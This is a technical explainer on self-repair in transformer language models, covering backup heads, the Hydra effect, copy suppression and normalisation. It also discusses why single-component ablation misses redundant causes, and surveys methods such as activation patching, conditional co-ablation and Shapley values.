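Many of the remaining weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent lowered the error on average, though many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 per cent of all the weights would account for 90 per cent of the benefit. That estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it may not hold when many are removed at once.

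Another feature in the same model shows that single weights can mislead. It responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel at every position. Together they supply at most about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active. If a researcher removed only one route, the feature's input would vary strongly with position, so each route would seem essential, even though removing both would change the input much less.

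## Backup heads and self-repair

The first clear case of self-repair came from a simple task involving names in GPT-2 small.

### The indirect-object circuit

The prompt about John, Mary and the store, which the model should complete with "Mary", is an example of the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this task. (This is Kevin Wang, not the author of the 2026 communication map.) They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

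The circuit has 26 attention heads, including the inhibition heads, which steer three "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They copy other names too. The name they attend to is among their five strongest outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

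Wang and colleagues removed all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, which preserve the sentence's grammar but not the identity of the people in it. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although the model should have failed without these heads.

The researchers measured every head's direct effect again in the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers subtracted less than before, and one of them now contributed towards the right name. Wang and colleagues picked eight of the newly active heads and called them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that all eight rank near the bottom in importance when researchers remove one head at a time from the intact model.

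Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the repeated name, and one seems to track the subject of the clause. A head that copies both names equally would barely favour the correct one, so some of the backup heads couldn't replace the name movers on their own. The choice of eight was partly arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they kept only heads whose effect exceeded 2 per cent.

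### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and a different task. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They applied resample ablation to one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

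In examples from McGrath et al. (2023), ablating one attention layer caused a single later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

To measure the compensation across all prompts, they compared what each later layer added directly to the logit before and after the ablation, and summed the differences:

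$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{c}\left(\mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{normal}}\right).$$

Here $c$ runs over all later attention and MLP layers, and $\mathrm{DE}_c$ is the direct contribution of layer $c$. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the total effect of an ablation is the ablated layer's lost contribution plus this compensation.

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit, a later attention layer adds 0.5, and a later MLP layer subtracts 1.2. After we ablate the earlier attention layer, the later one adds 1.4 and the MLP layer subtracts only 0.7. Their contributions rise by 0.9 and 0.5, so the compensation is 1.4 and the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

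In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution on average, as in this example. Compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. Early layers contributed almost nothing directly, so there was little to restore, and the last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

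The name "Hydra" describes only part of this compensation. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was ablated. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention layers contributed more to the compensation. After ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

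When an earlier component is removed, a later one may stop cancelling its output or may substitute for it, and these two responses can produce the same total effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models. In the first, the later component always cancels what the earlier one writes, so the output is 0 with or without the earlier component. In the second, the later component writes nothing when the earlier one writes 1, and writes 1 itself when the earlier one is missing, so the output is always 1. Removing the earlier component leaves both outputs unchanged, but only the second model contains a substitute.

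### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B, a less drastic intervention than removing a whole layer. They used a million tokens of the model's training text, which is more varied than factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

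Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, including in GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average. Even for the same head, the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, there was no clear relationship between how much a head contributed and how much the logit fell without it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

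Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired", holds, and that it's unlikely a single mechanism explains self-repair. They measured only what a head adds directly to the logits, so their results can't show whether the model repairs heads that mainly supply other components. They remarked that the model doesn't seem to repair previous-token and induction heads. But Wang's 2026 results for GPT-2 small suggest that other heads can compensate for much of the loss of a previous-token head.

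### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia models, where the heads and the MLP layer run in parallel and no component can respond to the removal of a head. It comes from the divisor in the final normalisation. If this is $S$ in the normal run and $S'$ after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

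Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the removed head had contributed 0.5, and the stream is slightly smaller without it, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss, although no other component has changed what it writes. A 2 per cent change in scale has this large an effect because it applies to the whole logit, not just to the head's contribution.

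Components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shrinks the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The LayerNorm divisor fell on 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation.

They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent. Although they sometimes describe this figure as a share of the repair, they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, capped for each token between 0 and 100 per cent. As they point out, the result could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the head's entire contribution in 30 per cent of cases. They advise treating the figure as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measurement of its size.

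Layer normalization divides the residual stream by its scale in every run, whether or not a head has been removed. When removing a head makes that scale smaller, the outputs of the remaining components are divided by less and so count for more. This form of self-repair doesn't require a backup component that stays inactive until another fails.

### Erasure with nothing left to erase

Removing a component also stops later components from erasing what it wrote to the residual stream. If the component adds 1 to a logit and later components subtract 0.7 in response, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, this counts as 0.7 of self-repair, and they call the effect anti-erasure.

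Individual neurons account for some of this self-repair. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution on more than 40 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most. The neuron responsible varied with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

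Attention heads can counteract predictions made by earlier components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, a head in the second-to-last layer, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

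The head's weights are suited to copy suppression. For 96 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 85 per cent, the attended token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Copy suppression is therefore the head's main activity across ordinary text, and it usually improves predictions.

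In the indirect-object task, the name movers promote "Mary", so the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Ablating the name movers leaves much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

This kind of repair also involves no reserve component. An existing component subtracts less from the output because the output has already fallen, so it can restore at most what it had been subtracting.

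The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If a researcher removes the earlier one, the predicted name stays strong and the later head suppresses it more, so self-repair in this case restores a contribution against the right answer.

### Heads that attend to something else

Most of the remaining repair comes from the backup name movers, which subtract little from the correct name's logit in the normal run but add to it after the ablation. According to McDougall and colleagues, when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less, so without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy that name.

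The researchers don't know exactly what the backup heads respond to. The name movers write strongly along the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", but removing this direction from the change that reached the backup heads made little difference to most of them. The relevant signal must therefore lie mostly elsewhere in the name movers' output.

Backup heads may also respond indirectly to the loss of the name-copying heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in other models. Removing the name-copying heads entirely made the backup heads contribute more, but hiding the name-copying heads' output from the backup heads alone did not. This suggests that the backup heads respond largely to what the components in between write to the residual stream.

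Backup heads come closer to a reserve than any of the other mechanisms, because they can do work that they don't normally do. But they aren't simply idle until another head fails. Rushing and Nanda found that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names in an intact model. They also start to do so on the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different roles can look redundant on a narrow task.

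### A switch or a slope

Deleting a component can't show whether a backup head switches on when something fails or responds gradually all the time, because deletion compares only two conditions. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the strength of a signal step by step. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the verdict.

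They set these neurons to a series of values, or doses, labelled $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. Within this range, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

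Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, typically to within 9 per cent of a component's range.

The weights partly predicted the slopes. Components whose input directions matched the core's output directions more closely tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In GPT-2 small, tested on the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

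Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present, not a reserve switching on. Their results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these tasks and within the normal range of the signal. But a straight-line response doesn't rule out a backup. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5. The component then follows the law exactly and contributes nothing at the normal dose, so it opposes nothing in the normal run. When the signal is gone, it contributes 0.5, which replaces part of what was lost.

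Renormalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in their tests, compared with 30 per cent in Rushing and Nanda's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, and replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues measured how self-repair changes with model size. Starting with the strongest, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name and split the result into parts:

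$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference, and $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the removed heads. $R$ is the amount regained because copy suppression weakens, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from normalisation.

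They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed about the same amount in each. They repeated the test while holding some of the responding heads at their normal outputs to block their responses.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
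| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative number means that the model favoured the right name more after the heads were removed than before. The three smallest models slightly overcorrected, while the three largest lost more than half of what the removed heads had contributed.

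One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the normal run, the suppression heads reduced the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. The net response of the other heads also shrank. However, the backup heads were still active in the largest model. Holding them at their normal outputs reduced its logit difference by another 0.30, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may partly cancel when the response is spread over many heads. One head accounted for at least 90 per cent of the positive response in the 1B model, but 34 heads were needed to reach that share in the 12B model.

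The trend also appeared when the researchers rounded the name-copying heads' weights to four bits, which damaged the heads without removing them. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 91 per cent in the largest, though not steadily.

Large models do not necessarily repair themselves less. The Chinchilla model restored about 70 per cent after losing a middle layer, while Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size, restored about a third. The experiments differed in the models' training, the task and the parts removed, so any of these could matter as much as size. Gupta and colleagues tested only one task, with prompts built from templates.

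### Why self-repair exists

Self-repair seems wasteful because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. It is therefore unclear why training would produce a model that uses parameters for it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair. Dropout removes random parts of a network's signal during training, which discourages reliance on any one part. But Chinchilla and the Pythia models were trained without dropout and still show self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary. It may still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. However, GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, and Pythia doesn't, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. Training the same model with and without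 dropout would be a better test.

McGrath and colleagues suggest a variant of this idea. If training updates occasionally break a component by accident, the model would undergo "natural dropout" and benefit from being robust to it. They present this as a conjecture, and neither their study nor the later ones test it.

Another explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer reduces the remaining error in the current prediction in the stream. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one to detect the signal that a name is needed copies it. If that head is missing, the signal remains in the stream, and a later head can copy the name instead.

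This hypothesis fits the finding that the backup heads move names in other text, and do so when they receive the name movers' input. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that reduce their own contribution when they read their own output. When they tripled the output of one head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the stream that the head reads, the head contributed less than before. But the hypothesis can't explain everything, because some work, such as detecting a repeated name and passing its position to the name movers, needs several components in a fixed order, and a later layer can't easily repeat it.

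Much self-repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that help the intact model. Copy suppression improves that model's predictions, so training would favour it even if no head ever failed. The same may be true of other kinds of erasure. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, and later layers corrected this. In the two largest models, the preference was strongest at the output. The researchers suggest that suppression develops to correct the excess. Suppression and the excess broadly rose and fell together during training, which supports this but doesn't prove it.

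If self-repair through normalisation, erasure and copy suppression is a by-product, there is no need to explain why a model would use parameters to prepare for future damage. This explanation is less complete for backup heads, because their response adds something new. Step-by-step refinement is the more plausible explanation for them, although the evidence comes mostly from one task in one small model.

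Models can also recover from damaged prompts, but this is little evidence of why they recover from damaged components. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on intact number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8" and then corrupted some of the numbers. Their main model still gave the right next number half the time when 40 per cent of the sequence was wrong. They call this problem "related but distinct" from self-repair. Every component still works, and the redundancy is in the prompt, where the remaining numbers reveal the rule. The models were also trained with dropout, so the experiment can't rule out dropout as a cause either.

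### Backups and spare parts

When one component of a transformer is ablated, others compensate without any signal that it has failed. The sum in the residual stream doesn't show whether the components that wrote to it were working. Compensation occurs even under resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with a normal one from another prompt and so leaves no gap or error to detect.

A backup head therefore responds to the contents of the stream, regardless of what caused them. It can become active in an intact model because the text didn't activate an earlier head, and it can stay inactive after a failure that leaves its input unchanged. Its response also depends on the prompt and on what the other components write, so unlike an identical spare engine, it may restore too little or too much. If another head supplied the missing signal, the backup should become inactive again, even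 though the name movers were still gone.

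## What removing a component shows

A component can be neither redundant nor irrelevant even if removing it changes nothing, though researchers often infer that it must be one or the other. One problem with this inference is that some backup heads matter only once the name movers are gone. A single ablation also can't distinguish a redundant component from an irrelevant one.

### Pruned attention heads

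Researchers have long made this inference when pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model with 96 attention heads in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 based on overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

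Each test left all the other heads in place, so it showed only whether the model could spare a head given the rest of the model. Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads, and 40 per cent of the heads in the language model BERT, without a noticeable loss. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, so although the model could spare most of its heads one at a time, it could not spare all of those heads together.

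Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the ten remaining heads could learn to do more. Their result shows that a model with ten encoder heads can translate almost as well as one with 48, but not that the original model made no use of the other 38.

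*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites these results as "indicating redundancy", but adds that a head's effect can depend on context. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where pruning can remove all but about one head per hidden feature. With eight heads and three features, for example, it could remove about five heads. The procedure also rescales the output after pruning, so each remaining head contributes more.

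### Three ways to combine two components

Suppose components A and B each write 1 along the same direction of an otherwise empty residual stream, with no normalisation. A later component that reads that direction receives 2. The result of an ablation depends on how this later component responds to the sum.

Let $D$ be the damage from a removal, meaning the amount by which the reader's output falls. The interaction between A and B is the part of the joint damage that the separate damages don't account for:

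$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

| Gate | Reader's output | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 if it receives at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 if it receives at least 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADD | Whatever it receives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The inference fails in the OR case, where removing either A or B alone changes nothing even though the output depends entirely on the pair. In the AND case, removing either one eliminates the whole output of 1, so the separate effects add up to 2. Single ablations predict the joint result only in the ADD case.

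The outputs of A and B don't change across the three cases, so the type of gate depends on the component that reads them. The same two components can form an OR gate for one reader and an AND gate for another.

Few real components have such sharp thresholds, so real interactions take intermediate values. In GPT-2 small's copying community, for example, the interaction is +57.5 percentage points, meaning that freezing all 25 heads together reduces copying by that much more than the sum of the losses from freezing the previous-token head alone and the other 24 alone.

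### Causes that single removals miss

Philosophers have long discussed the OR case under the name overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered. On a simple counterfactual account, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. Ablation relies on the same test and can miss causes in the same way.

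Preemption is a related case. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and expects single ablations to find the main cause but not the backup. This is correct if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, removing either component alone changes nothing and removing both eliminates the behavior, as in an OR gate. To tell preemption from overdetermination, a researcher also has to check what each component contributes in the intact run, for instance by measuring its direct effect.

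In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Erasure in a transformer can have this structure, because when a later component cancels what an earlier one writes, removing the earlier one also removes the cancellation. The earlier component has no spare, but it affects what the later one does. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components in a circuit for their effect on other components, even if removing them doesn't change the output.

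Mueller argues against accepting a quick test that misses a few causes, because a model may represent some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, which would make the gaps systematic. But Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

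### Restoring a component instead of removing it

A researcher can also run the test in reverse, by running the altered prompt, on which the behaviour is absent, and restoring one component's output from the original run. Both this test and the earlier one, which inserts a component's output from the altered prompt into the original run, are forms of activation patching. In the OR case, restoring A alone brings the reader's output back from 0 to 1, although removing A alone had no effect. In the AND case, restoring A alone has no effect, although removing it reduces the output to 0.

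Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify the connections in circuits. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the removal test finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoration test finds it, and to an ADDER gate (their name for the ADD case) if both do. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, connections into the same OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates tended to combine different functions. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

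This is evidence that OR-like redundancy occurs in a real language model, though the model is small and was tested on a single task. The labels depend on the thresholds. If the removal test keeps many more connections than the restoration test, some ADDER connections are labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two tests keep about the same number of connections, which is reasonable but assumes something about how common each gate is.

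Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two tests is itself an interaction:

$$\text{removal effect} = \text{restoration effect} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

INT measures how much a component's contribution depends on everything else that changes with the prompt. Its sign is the opposite of the one in the table of gates, so INT is −1 for a component in an OR gate (0 = 1 − 1) and +1 for a component in an AND gate (1 = 0 + 1).

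In a test of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest increase from any head. Removing the same head lowered it by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. The heads that help detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern. Restoring them one at a time does almost nothing, because the later heads that use their output are still processing a prompt with no repeated name. Each test therefore ranks a different group of heads too low.

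The choice of altered prompt also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is zero if the later computation responds linearly over the relevant range, and that it tends to shrink as the two prompts become more alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When all the names in the indirect-object prompt changed, the correlation was 0.509. Using very similar prompts could avoid most of the interaction, but it hides real components. If the altered prompt only swaps the two names, the removal test ranks all four of the circuit's known induction heads outside the top 26.

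### Interactions among many components

The pairwise formula extends to any set of components $T$. If $D(R)$ is the damage from removing the set $R$, and $|R|$ is the number of components in it, then

$$I_T = \sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}D(R), \qquad D(M) = \sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq M} I_T.$$

The formula on the left subtracts the damage that smaller sets account for. The formula on the right sums the interactions to give the damage from removing any set $M$. When $T$ is a single component, $I_T$ is the damage from removing it.

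Testing pairs is not always enough. Suppose a reader fires if it receives at least 1, and three components each write 1. Removing any one or two of them doesn't stop the reader from firing, but removing all three does, so the only non-zero interaction is the three-way one. A researcher would need to test more than 67 million sets to check every combination of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit.

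Large interactions do occur in this circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, which gives an interaction of −2.52. The two groups aren't a simple AND gate, because then removing the 118 heads would have no effect once the circuit was gone. A negative interaction can also come from a chain, where one component produces something another uses. All 36 pairs of an inhibition head and a head that helps it locate the repeated name had negative interactions.

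*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives a clear example of components that matter more together than individually. Ye trained four-layer transformers to sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Some components scored highly on a gradient-based measure of how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a component's weights, but had little effect when removed alone. Across ten training runs, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

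The fourteenfold difference Ye reports is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss, rather than to the sum of the single losses, so two components whose effects simply added would give a ratio of 2. The result also varied widely between runs. In one run, the single removals slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint removal reduced it from 73 per cent to zero. In another, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14, less than the 18 points expected if the effects simply added.

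Ye describes the gradient measure as overvaluing these components. One could also argue that the gradient measure correctly identified an important group that the single ablations missed. Neither measure alone showed that the components were dispensable individually but not together.

### Finding a dormant backup

No score for individual components that relies only on the intact model can reliably identify a completely dormant backup. A small example proves it. Let the output be

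$$y = q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it isn't, and $b$ is the activity of a backup, normally 1. A third component, $n$, also has an activity of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

In the intact model, $q$ is 1 and the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing the backup or slightly changing its activity therefore has no effect on the output, and the same is true of $n$. The backup and $n$ have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three measurements must be the same for both. If the main component is missing, $q$ is 0 and the output equals $b$. Removing the backup then reduces the output to 0, while removing $n$ still changes nothing.

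In 2026, researchers introduced conditional co-ablation, a method that makes this comparison for every candidate. A researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the name movers. The method then removes each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$, and calculates

$$\text{score}(u \mid S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

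Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ from the intact model, and $\delta_{u\mid S}$ is the further change from removing $u$ when $S$ is already gone. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across tokens, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect on $\mathcal{E}$, and changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens have little.

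If we measure damage in logits, the difference between the two changes is exactly the sum of all interactions that involve $u$ and at least one member of $S$:

$$\delta_{u\mid S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}.$$

The method can't separate these interactions, and some may cancel out. But it needs only about two runs of the model per candidate instead of one per combination.

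The test of conditional co-ablation used the indirect-object circuit. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. AUC measured how well the score ranked those eight above other heads. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941. Without subtracting each head's effect in the intact model, the AUC was 0.758, because heads that had been important all along also ranked highly.

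The score also depends on removing the right primary set. When the developers removed other sets of heads, matched for depth and effect on the output, the AUC averaged 0.40, no better than guessing. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation wasn't the source of the signal.

A high score shows that a head's effect grows after the removal, but doesn't show that the head compensates for it. To test whether the top-scoring heads compensate, the developers removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they instead froze the eight known backups, and by 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, though the result for random heads varied greatly. Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest without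 the subtraction lowered it by only 0.03. This is good evidence that the method finds heads that compensate for the removal.

Other tests were less decisive. The developers measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the whole model's response. Adding the eight selected heads to an incomplete circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, but adding heads ranked without the subtraction reduced it to 0.18. They also removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups. The two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, which isn't close when the intact value is 2.57. Removing random heads in place of the selected ones was only slightly worse, at 1.24 apart.

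Beyond this circuit, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The developers also used the method to complete induction circuits in eight other models. The heads it selected improved the circuit more than random heads did in all eight models, but they outperformed the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

The list of known backups is also imperfect as ground truth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers affect the logit difference by about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present. Other backups did respond when the name movers were removed. The effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The two studies measure different things, since conditional co-ablation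 counts any change in the output probabilities, not just the gap between two names. Still, the term "backup head" seems to cover several kinds of behaviour.

Conditional co-ablation also needs a primary set to start from. With name movers, researchers already knew which heads to remove. If two components form a perfect OR gate, removing either one alone has no effect, so single ablations don't show which to remove first.

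### Averaging over every combination

Another response to interactions is to test a component in many partial versions of the model and take an average. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this. Imagine switching on the components of an empty model one by one in random order, and crediting each with the improvement it brings when it joins. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

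$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ components and $V(S)$ is the model's performance when only the components in $S$ work.

In the OR case, whichever component joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each has a value of ½. In the AND case, whichever joins second raises the output, so each again has a value of ½. In the ADD case, each has a value of 1. The Shapley value is nonzero for both components in an OR gate, whereas single ablations show no effect for either. But it is the same for OR and AND, even though removing one component leaves the output unchanged in OR and reduces it to 0 in AND.

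The interaction formula explains why. A Shapley value is a component's own damage plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I_T}{|T|}.$$

Each component's Shapley value is ½ for both OR (0 + ½) and AND (1 − ½). The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't show whether a component is replaceable.

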